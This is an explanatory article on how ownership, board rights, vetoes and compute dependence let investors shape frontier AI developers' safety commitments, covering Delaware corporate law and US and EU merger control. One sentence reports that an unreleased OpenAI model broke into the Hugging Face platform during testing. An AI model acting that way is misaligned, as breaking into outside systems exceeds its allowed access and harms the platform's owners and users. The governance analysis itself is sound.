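# Who Controls a Frontier AI Developer, and What That Means for Its Safety Commitments

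## What does it mean to control an AI developer, and why do safety commitments depend on it?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Both have published safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test their models, what safeguards they will use and when they will hold a model back. Such commitments may be voluntary, contractual or required by statute.

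Controlling a company means having the power to decide its important matters. Different bodies of law set different thresholds for that power, so an investor can control a company for one legal purpose but not for another. A company acts only through people, so its safety commitments depend on who controls it. Someone decides whether to keep a commitment, and others may be able to replace that person or rewrite the commitment.

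Decisions to delay, restrict or halt a model are safety decisions, and stockholders bear their cost in later revenue and higher bills, which gives them a reason to want a say. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had held back work of its own in August. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The article also described a new monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs.

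### Shares, votes and the people who decide

A company's ownership is divided into shares, and the people or organizations that hold them are stockholders. A share usually carries both an economic interest, which is a claim on part of the company's value, and voting power, but a stockholder can have a larger portion of one than of the other. Suppose a company issues 900 ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 founders' shares with ten votes each, all with the same claim on profits. The founders have 10% of the economic interest but 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%. A minority investor is anyone who holds less than half of a company's equity (the total of its shares), with or without votes. The founders are therefore minority investors, but together they can decide any vote that requires a simple majority.

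At both OpenAI and Anthropic, voting power is not proportional to ownership. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters after its November 2026 stock-market listing. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity in OpenAI's business but appoints and removes all of the business's directors.

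Stockholders ordinarily elect a company's directors, who together form the board. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other senior managers, whom company law calls officers, make the daily decisions, which normally include whether to release a model. A stockholder who disagrees with a release decision therefore cannot vote on it directly. The stockholder has to gather enough votes to change the board, and the new board must then instruct the chief executive to decide differently or appoint someone who will. That usually takes weeks or months, while a model can be released in a day.

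Investors often bargain for a quicker form of control called a veto right, or protective provision. This is a term in a contract or in the company's founding charter that lets its holder block listed actions, such as a sale of the company or a new class of shares. The holder cannot order anything to happen. For example, an investor with a veto over new share classes cannot force the release of a model that the chief executive has held back. But the chief executive knows that the investor could make the next round of fundraising harder.

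Both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose. This duty lets directors consider more than returns, but it does not change anyone's voting power. A board that delays a model on safety grounds can cite the duty if a stockholder complains about lost revenue, but a board that releases the model can cite it too, because returns are one of the things it must balance.

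### What makes a commitment firm

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The difference between willing and required matters because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise but not a binding one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) calls it a voluntary framework.

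OpenAI has also made promises to a regulator. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum preserves the foundation's power over directors and lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release. Because the state is a party to the memorandum, OpenAI's management cannot change it on its own.

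How firmly a statutory duty binds a developer depends on how much the statute itself specifies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to that requirement. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI defines the risk tiers it uses to judge what is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel), the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than "for approval". OpenAI publishes these changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the framework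 refers readers to an appendix of the company's voluntary framework. OpenAI therefore cannot abolish the duty, but its own staff write most of the content, and the public can rely most on being told when that content changes.

### Who may amend the two frameworks, and who decides on release

That appendix belongs to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document with which the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to develop or ship. The procedure has four steps:

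1. Staff test a model and report its capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group recommends that the company deploy the model, test it further or protect it better.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any risk that remains.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

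The advisory group is a weak check by design. The chief executive or a designee appoints its chair, appoints its members to one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

Amendments follow the same path. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision-making process. In practice, the person who decides whether a model meets the rules also decides what the rules are, unless the board steps in.

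OpenAI can also relax its safeguards without amending anything. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

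This arrangement came under strain in 2026. For a model at the Critical level, the framework's highest, the 2025 text tells the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model then and expected to update the text before it did. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite after finding that its upcoming Astra model might already be at that level, and after another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that by 1 September the company had designated Astra as its first Critical model, with stronger safeguards for release. Constantin reports that work on Astra did pause, but OpenAI itself had to write the standard for lifting the halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September the company was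 still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. Stokel-Walker, writing on 19 November, still placed the final release decision with the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee.

Anthropic amends its policy more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the ninth version in under three years and the fifth of 2026. Under the 2025 edition, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who carries out the policy) made deployment decisions and proposed changes to the text. The board approved those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors. The 2025 rule is some evidence of the current one, but version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite and may have changed it.

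However, the company's notes on later versions suggest the same thing. Anthropic (2026) recorded that version 3.2, in April 2026, authorized the trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. The listed powers did not include a veto over amendments.

Management does not always have the final say on releasing a model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a special case based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If Anthropic goes ahead with a release partly because this risk is small, the board and the trust must both approve. This rule applies when a competitor has already released a model, which is probably when commercial pressure is greatest. The company's listing documents offer less assurance about other releases.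 Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

Anthropic also stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the policy doesn't require it. That freedom is useful, but a pause that no rule requires is fragile because the company can end it whenever it chooses.

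Easy amendment is not a defect in itself. OpenAI says it rewrote its text, which dated mostly from 2023, because it no longer fit the systems the company builds. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, partly to get better results, and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Amendments can also weaken or strengthen a commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover, and in April 2026 it gave the trust more oversight. A rule that nobody could change would have blocked both amendments. Outsiders can therefore rely less on the text than on the people able to change it, and anyone who can replace or pressure those people has some control over the commitment too.

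### Four sources of power

An investor who wanted to change a safety decision, or the framework behind it, could try to do so through any of these:

- Votes. A holder of most of the votes can normally elect the board. A smaller holder sometimes can as well, because many stockholders never vote. If holders of only 70% of the votes take part, 36% is a majority of those cast.
- The right to choose directors. A contract or charter can let someone name directors whatever their shareholding. One seat out of seven brings information and a voice in the room, while four seats bring the board itself, and with it the power to dismiss the chief executive.
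- Veto rights. These reach a safety decision directly only if the list of blockable actions includes something the decision needs, such as a budget or a change to the charter. Otherwise they serve as bargaining chips.
- Dependence on money or computing power. A developer may rely on one investor for its next round of funding, or on one compute provider (a cloud or chip company) for the machines that train and run its models. That party may get its way with no votes, no seats and no vetoes. This is the hardest of the four to see from outside, since it need not appear in any charter.

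Holding one of these powers is different from using it. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within four days under pressure from employees and investors. A power that has never been used is harder to interpret. If a committee has never halted a release, its members may never have had cause to, or they may have lacked the nerve. Managers may also have expected a halt and fixed the problem beforehand, in which case the power worked without being used. An investor's unused veto is ambiguous in the same way. Public information seldom shows which explanation is right. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little.

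The central question is whether someone with less than half of an AI developer can override a safety decision. In the strict sense, an investor overrides a decision by using one of the four powers, or threatening to, and thereby changing what management or the board had decided or was about to decide. An investor who argues for an earlier release has not overridden anything if the argument fails or if it persuades the chief executive on the merits. But if a compute provider hints that it may cut off supply, and the developer shortens a safety test as a result, that is an override, even though nobody voted.

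## How does corporate law decide who controls a company?

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs relations between their stockholders and directors. Delaware's courts ask who controls a company for a fairly narrow reason. A stockholder with enough power over the board owes duties to the company and to the other stockholders, and the courts need to know who that is. They call such a holder a controlling stockholder. An investor can have a great deal of influence over an AI developer and still fall outside the term. (Nasdaq's "controlled company" label is a separate matter, which concerns the exchange's own rules for boards.)

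Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, directors manage a corporation's business or oversee the people who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. But if directors serve staggered terms, stockholders usually need cause to remove one, and if the charter lets a special class of shares elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, stressed in the 2024 case *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension* that a majority holder's power over directors' jobs does not include a right to manage the company.

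### The test, and what follows from it

The Delaware Supreme Court restated its test in the *Oracle* case in January 2025 and quoted it a year later in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). It has two steps:

1. Count the votes. A court presumes that anyone with more than 50% of the voting power is in control. Economic interest doesn't matter here, so founders with a tenth of the value and 53% of the votes would qualify.
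2. If the holder has less than that, presume that it is not in control. A plaintiff can still prove actual control, either over the company's business in general or over one particular transaction. The plaintiff has to show potent voting power combined with power over management, to the point where the holder effectively controls the board.

A controlling stockholder owes a fiduciary duty of loyalty, so it may not use its power over the company to enrich itself at the other stockholders' expense. It may still vote its own shares as it likes.

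Whether a stockholder counts as controlling also affects how closely a court reviews a deal. Courts ordinarily apply the business judgment rule, presuming that directors acted faithfully and declining to second-guess them. When a controlling stockholder is on both sides of a transaction, the traditional standard is entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Judges can seldom dismiss such a case at the outset, so the defendants face years of expense and possibly a trial.

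Courts apply that closer review only when there is a conflict of interest, so it has limited use for safety decisions. Suppose a controlling stockholder presses a developer to release a model three months early. If all stockholders gain in proportion to their shares, the business judgment rule probably applies because there is no conflicted deal. If the controller also sells the developer its computing power, and the early release increases those sales, the other stockholders can argue that the controller took a benefit they did not share. The risk to the public from a shortened safety test would not give them a claim under this doctrine in either case.

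### How much power is enough?

The leading example of minority control is *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc.* (1994). Alcatel, a telecommunications group, owned 43.3% of Lynch, an equipment maker, and had chosen five of Lynch's eleven directors. Lynch's charter required an 80% vote for any merger, so Alcatel could block one on its own.

At a board meeting in August 1986, Alcatel opposed new contracts for Lynch's top five managers. One of its directors told the others, "You have to do what we tell you." Two of the independent directors favored renewal, but after a third warned that management might "win the battle and lose the war", the board voted the contracts down. Alcatel also blocked the purchase of a company whose fiber-optic technology Lynch wanted. The trial judge found that the other directors had given way because of Alcatel's shareholding, not because they thought it was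 right, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding. If an investor did the same to a board weighing a safety delay, it would be overriding a safety decision in the strict sense.

The Court of Chancery considered a company that could hardly function without one of its stockholders in *In re KKR Financial Holdings LLC Shareholder Litigation* (2014). KKR, a private equity firm, owned less than 1% of KKR Financial, but a KKR affiliate ran the company day to day under a management agreement. KKR Financial had no employees or premises of its own. Ending the agreement without cause at the end of 2012 would have cost KKR Financial about $252.6 million, more than the $221.9 million it had in cash. When KKR bought the company for $2.6 billion, stockholders sued, arguing that KKR had controlled it all along.

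The court dismissed the claim. It accepted that KKR managed the company's daily operations and that the agreement made the company unattractive to any other buyer. But the test was whether KKR controlled the board when the board approved the merger. KKR could not appoint directors, remove them or veto their decisions, and investors had known about the agreement when they bought their shares. The judge reasoned that every contract constrains a company to some degree, and that such a constraint does not make the other party a controller. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015).

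*KKR Financial* is the most important of these cases for compute providers. A developer that trains its models on one supplier's machines, and would pay heavily to switch, is in a position similar to KKR Financial's. Under Delaware law, that dependence alone does not make the supplier a controlling stockholder.

The Court of Chancery also went through earlier decisions, and the size of the stake turns out to be a poor guide to the result:

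| Holder and company | Stake | Controller? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and Comcast, in At Home | 17.1% together | Plausibly, so the case went ahead | They could shut down the board by vetoing its actions |
| Castle Harlan, in Morton's | 27.7% | No | It had two employees on a board with eight unaffiliated directors |
| Nelson Carbonell, in Cysive | 35% | Yes | He was founder, chairman and chief executive, and could dominate a contested election |
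| ReliaStar, in Superior Vision | 44% | No | It used a contractual right to block dividends, which was not control of the board |
| The largest holder of Western National | 46% | No | The plaintiffs did not show that it actually ran the business |

In At Home, Cox and Comcast could stop the board from functioning, whereas ReliaStar could block one kind of decision in Superior Vision. A typical investor's veto over a sale or a new share class looks much more like ReliaStar's.

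Courts also disagree about how far a founder's personal standing can make up for missing votes. Elon Musk held about 22% of Tesla when its board approved his 2018 pay package, worth around $56 billion (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*). In January 2024, the Court of Chancery found in *Tornetta v. Musk* that he had controlled that particular transaction. It reasoned partly that a "distortion field" around Musk kept the board from bargaining at arm's length, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. The court canceled the package because Musk had not proved it was fair. Stockholders approved it again in June 2024, but the court refused to change its decision.

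In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay package. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (2025) notes that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty, and agreed only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* lists whether Musk was a controlling stockholder among the unanswered questions. The trial court's finding of control therefore remains, but the Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected it.

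In *Oracle*, the Delaware courts reached the opposite result, even though the shareholder's stake was larger. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, held about 28% of the company when it agreed in 2016 to buy NetSuite, a software business in which he also had a large holding. The courts held that Ellison had not controlled the deal. He had stayed out of the negotiations, which a committee of independent directors handled, whereas Musk had been closely involved in settling his own pay. Under the judge-made test, a minority holder's conduct in the transaction could matter more than a few percentage points of voting power.

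### The 2025 definition

Delaware's legislature intervened in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes it as widely viewed as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state because of recent rulings. The bill rewrote section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), which deals with conflicted transactions. Someone is now a controlling stockholder under that section only by one of three routes, counting the holdings of affiliates and associates:

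- Majority votes: owning or controlling most of the voting power in the election of directors, or of the directors who hold most of the board's votes.
- A right to choose the board: being able, by contract or otherwise, to cause the election of nominees of one's own choosing who make up a majority of the board or hold most of its votes.
- Equivalent power: having power functionally equivalent to a majority holder's, through at least one-third of the voting power together with the power to exercise managerial authority over the business.

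The right to choose the board can establish control without a minimum shareholding, so it is the relevant test for a body like the OpenAI Foundation, whose power over directors far exceeds its share of the equity. Equivalent power is harder to establish because it requires both one-third of the votes and managerial authority.

The older cases show how much this changes. Musk, with about 22% of Tesla, and Cox and Comcast, with 17.1% of At Home, fall below the one-third minimum, so they could not be controllers by the equivalent-power route, whatever they did in the boardroom. Carbonell, who ran Cysive with 35%, would probably still qualify. Alcatel is less clear because, although it had well over a third of the votes, a court would have to decide whether intimidating a board into compliance amounts to managerial authority. Among AI developers, an outside investor with 30% of the votes could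 not qualify by that route, however much pressure it put on management. Several investors could qualify together as a "control group" only if they had an agreement or understanding and jointly met the definition.

The bill also made conflicted deals easier to defend. In the 2024 *Match* case, the Delaware Supreme Court had held that a controller needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority stockholders to get the lenient business judgment rule. Under the new section 144, either approval normally protects the deal if it meets the section's conditions on disclosure and good faith. A controller needs both only when it is taking the company private, and even then it can instead prove that the deal was fair. An investor's nomination of a director is no longer, by itself, evidence that the director has a conflict. So an AI developer could, in principle, appoint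 an investor's nominee to the committee that reviews a contract with that investor, if the nominee had no other material tie to the investor.

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law within weeks. He alleged that the company had overpaid its majority stockholder for an interest in an Idaho wind project. A committee had approved the purchase, but the public stockholders had not voted on it. Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to do equity and wiped out existing claims. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and decides whether a deal meets the conditions for protection. The court also reasoned that the legislature may change the substantive law the Court of Chancery applies. The law therefore covers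 older transactions, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025.

*Rutledge* did not settle whether the new definition replaces the judge-made test everywhere. Some law professors contend that it governs only the protections in section 144 and leaves the older law of control unchanged. On that reading, a court could still find that a 22% holder owed a controller's duties. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls the claim "jaw-dropping". The definitions apply "for purposes of this section", which supports the professors' reading. But the section also provides that no person "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting them, and that sentence would add very little if the definitions applied only to that section. The court in *Rutledge*, though not deciding this question, also described the bill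 as redirecting the judicial development of control. The broader reading looks more likely to win.

Whether the legislature was right to narrow the term depends partly on how courts had used it before. Bainbridge, in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, argues that judges had stretched it so far that they might eventually apply it to someone who owned no stock. But the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) points out that Delaware courts were finding control at low levels of ownership in the 1930s. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the court treated a president and chairman with about 11% of the stock as a controller.

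The change matters less for people who also run the company. Pollman and Will (2025) argue that courts had confused the duties of controllers with those of directors and officers. A chief executive owes a duty of loyalty whatever the size of their shareholding, and if they have compromised most of the board, a court may still apply entire fairness. An outside investor with no board seat or office owes such a duty only if it is a controlling stockholder. Otherwise, it can usually press for an earlier release in its own interest.

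### Can an investor buy the right to approve board decisions?

Investors can also bargain for power over decisions without using any of the three routes. Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, and the company signed an agreement that required its board to get his approval for many actions. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that several of the terms were invalid because they took away the board's statutory authority to manage the company (Richards, Layton & Finger, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*).

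The ruling alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature responded that year by adding section 122(18) to the DGCL. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, a corporation may now agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to get someone's consent first. These investors need no minimum stake. In return, the company must receive the minimum consideration its board thinks adequate, which can be as little as the investor's promise to act or refrain from acting.

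The appeal in *Moelis* did not test this new power. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the earlier decision because the fund had waited nine years to sue. To do so, it had to find that the terms were voidable (valid until someone successfully challenges them) rather than void from the start. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation of Stockholder Agreement* (2026) explains that the terms were voidable because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court left open whether the terms were valid and did not address the substance of the amendment. In practice, other stockholders need to object early.

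Section 122(18) appears broad enough to cover safety decisions. An investor with 10% of a developer could ask for a contract that requires the company to get the investor's consent before postponing a planned release by more than 30 days. That right would not make the investor a controlling stockholder, because the investor would have neither a third of the votes nor the power to choose the board. It could therefore block a safety delay without owing the other stockholders a controller's duties.

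A contract term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it in a charter. A developer could therefore protect its safety decisions by stating in its charter that no investor may have a say in them. A charter clause that merely authorizes the board to delay a release would not be enough, because under section 122(18) courts disregard that sort of conflict. At a public benefit corporation, opponents of the contract could also argue that it stops the directors from doing the balancing the law requires. That argument seems reasonable, but relying on it would be risky.

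### How far the public benefit statute protects a safety-minded board

According to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance returns, the interests of affected people and a public purpose, but does not set how much weight each gets.

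Suppose a board holds back a model for three more months of testing, giving up $2 billion in revenue, and a stockholder sues. The directors satisfy their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That standard is easy to meet. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a new conflict for a director who has to weigh further testing against revenue.

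Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a PBC's directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the charter says it does.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion of stock, while $2 million would be 0.0004%. Listing such a company would therefore let many more people sue, including small holders who pool their shares. Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must generally also have owned stock when the company made the decision they are challenging.

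People who are affected by the company but own no stock cannot sue on the ground that the board struck the wrong balance between competing interests. The directors must consider these people's interests, but the statute specifies that this creates no duty to them. Someone harmed by a model might still have a claim under other law, such as negligence. This makes OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general more valuable, because it gives a public official a role that the PBC statute does not.

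The obvious objection is that such a duty barely binds anyone. Even a board that released the model after an hour's informed discussion would pass the test. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and most of them bought their shares to make money. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not make the report public, and the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them.

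Defenders can reply that the statute mainly gives directors permission to put safety ahead of profit openly, without pretending that delaying a release will pay for itself later. A stockholder cannot win a lawsuit simply by proving that it lost money. A company that wants a stronger duty can write one into its charter, for instance by making a failure to balance competing interests count as disloyalty. The requirement that directors have no conflict of interest also has some force, because a director who stood to gain personally from an early release would lose the statute's protection.

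The reply is right about permission, but the PBC form adds less than it seems to, because directors of an ordinary corporation can already delay a product to avoid lawsuits or protect the company's reputation, and the business judgment rule will usually protect them. The PBC form helps most when a board admits that a delay will cost stockholders money even in the long run. The objection about compulsion still holds unless the charter adds something.

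Neither side's argument changes who can remove the directors. The duty to balance applies to directors, not stockholders, who can vote for whatever they think will make them richer. If people who dislike a safety delay hold a majority of the votes entitled to remove the directors, they can replace the board that ordered it, and the PBC statute does not protect the directors from removal.

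## How does merger law decide who controls a company?

Delaware's courts ask who controls a company to determine who owes duties to its stockholders, while competition authorities ask because the answer usually determines whether they may review a deal. An authority must first establish that it has jurisdiction, which normally requires that one business has gained some degree of control over another and that the businesses are large enough. It then examines whether the deal is likely to harm competition. If it finds no control, it normally has to end the review before reaching that question, even if the deal raises serious concerns.

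Several legislatures have set the threshold for merger review below a majority of the votes, though they disagree on how far below, because a majority threshold would miss many deals that change how companies compete. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), its guidance on which deals it may review, notes that control in EU merger law may differ from control in tax, banking or media law.

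### The United States

US law has the most mechanical definition, but it matters less than one might expect. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. Under the rule published by the FTC, 16 CFR 801.1(b), there are two ways to control a corporation:

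- holding 50% or more of its outstanding voting securities, which are securities that let their owner vote for directors now or after conversion;
- having the contractual power, at present, to designate 50% or more of its directors.

A right to half the profits, or to half the assets on dissolution, counts as control of a partnership or other entity without voting securities. The more recent wording in *Hart-Scott-Rodino Regulations* also applies the test based on the power to designate directors to nonprofit corporations, and has an equivalent test for the trustees of some trusts.

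The threshold is exactly 50%, so if two holders each have half the votes, both control the company. A holder with 49% of the votes and no right to name directors does not control it, however much it influences the board. Alcatel had less than half of Lynch's shares and board seats, so it would not have controlled Lynch under this rule, although Delaware's courts found that it did.

The HSR system uses control mainly to determine which companies count as one buyer, so that an investor cannot split a purchase among its subsidiaries. Whether a minority investor must file depends largely on the value of the voting securities it would hold, not on whether it would control the company. The minimum in 2026 is $133.9 million, which is less than 0.03% of a developer worth $500 billion.

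Many small holders avoid filing through an exemption for purchases made "solely for the purpose of investment". The FTC's rule limits it to investors that would hold 10% or less of the voting securities after the purchase and have no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. A passive investor can use the exemption to buy 6%, but not to buy another 7%, because it would then hold 13%. An investor that lobbies a developer to bring forward a major release probably isn't passive, so it could not use the exemption for its next purchase.

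The FTC and Justice Department's joint *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) raises the possibility of narrowing this exemption. The agencies are considering stating explicitly that it does not cover investors who use their shares to influence competitive decisions, including policies that may affect prices, quality or output. Postponing a model affects output, so an investor who uses its shares to oppose a safety delay could fall within that wording. But the only consequence would be a confidential filing that starts an antitrust review, which would not protect the delay.

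The agencies also described deals that escape filing. In some, a company licenses a rival's technology and hires its staff, leaving behind a legal entity that can no longer compete. In others, an investor buys convertible securities, which need no filing until the investor converts them into shares with present voting rights. By then, the investment may have changed the market.

The merger filing form is in dispute, but the dispute is over how much information the parties must supply and doesn't affect the 50% test. *Merger Control 2026* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) still gives 50% as the threshold. A longer form took effect in February 2025, and the agencies reviewed more than 3,000 filings while it was in force. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, and the agencies went back to the old form. The FTC appealed, but the appeal is on hold until 31 December (Epstein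 Becker Green, *HSR Form Dispute*, 2026). The FTC aims to publish any new proposal by the end of the year (Squire Patton Boggs, *HSR Update*, 2026).

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, whether or not the buyer gains control. In the classic example, du Pont, a chemicals company, bought 23% of General Motors in 1917–19 and went on to supply most of its paint and much of its fabric. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake violated section 7 because it had helped du Pont win that business on something other than merit. The government had sued some thirty years after the purchase, and it did not have to prove that du Pont controlled General Motors. The statute exempts stock bought purely as an investment, unless the owner uses it to reduce competition.

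Section 8 of the same act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small overlaps in sales. The ban applies regardless of shareholdings. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating the two companies' shared directors. The US agencies also apply the section to an investor that has different people represent it on the two boards. A fund that owned 3% of each of two rival AI developers could therefore break the law by taking a board seat at both, even though it controlled neither.

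### The European Union

EU law has a single concept of control, which is much more flexible than the HSR definition. The Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) applies to "concentrations", meaning mergers and other lasting changes of control. Under the main test, it covers a deal if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover of more than €250 million in the EU. The parties may not complete such a deal until the European Commission has cleared it.

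Article 3 defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company, through "rights, contracts or any other means". The Commission does not have to show that anyone has used this influence or plans to, only that it would be effective if used. An investor with the right to intervene may therefore have control even if it promises to remain passive.

The Commission's notice divides control into several forms. Positive sole control is the power to determine a company's strategic commercial decisions alone. It usually comes from a majority of the votes, but a minority holder has it too if its shares carry the right to appoint more than half the board. EU law, the HSR rule and Delaware's 2025 definition lead to similar results for such a holder.

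A minority stockholder can also have sole control in practice if the other stockholders are scattered or do not vote. The Commission looks at attendance at past meetings to judge whether the holder is likely to have a stable majority of the votes cast. In 1990 it found that the French paper company Arjomari controlled Wiggins Teape Appleton with 39% of the shares, because no other holder had more than 4%. An option to buy more shares does not normally count unless a binding agreement requires its holder to exercise it soon.

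Negative sole control belongs to a holder that can block strategic decisions but cannot impose them, when nobody else has the same power. Joint control exists when two or more holders can each block those decisions and so must agree on strategy. Both forms depend heavily on which vetoes an investor has:

| Veto over | Effect under the Commission's notice |
|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing senior managers | Usually gives decisive influence |
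| The budget | Usually gives decisive influence |
| A detailed business plan | Can be enough without any other veto |
| A general statement of business aims | One factor, not enough alone |
| Investments | Depends on how large they must be before the veto applies, and on how much investment matters in the market |
| Technology or new product lines | Can be important where these are central to competition |
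| Changes to the company's statutes, capital increases or decreases, sale or liquidation | Ordinary minority protection, which does not give control |

The budget sets what the company can do over the year, including what it invests, so managers have to negotiate their strategy with any investor that can reject it, even if that investor never votes against them. A veto over liquidation or new shares only stops others from changing what the investor bought or diluting its stake, and leaves managers free to run the business. Under EU law, an investor that owns 15% of a developer does not control it if the investor can block only a sale of the company. If the investor can also reject the annual budget, it probably does have control, although it would fall outside Delaware's 2025 definition.

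Under the notice, dependence on another firm can in exceptional circumstances give that firm control, through very important long-term supply agreements or supplier credit combined with structural links such as a shareholding. In the 1992 case *CCIE/GTE*, the Commission found no control because the commercial agreements were temporary. A majority holder may also have to share control with a minority holder if the company depends on the minority holder's money or know-how. The EU approach goes further than *KKR Financial*, in which the Delaware court asked only whether KKR controlled the board. Even in the EU, though, a supply contract without shares or board rights would rarely be enough for control.

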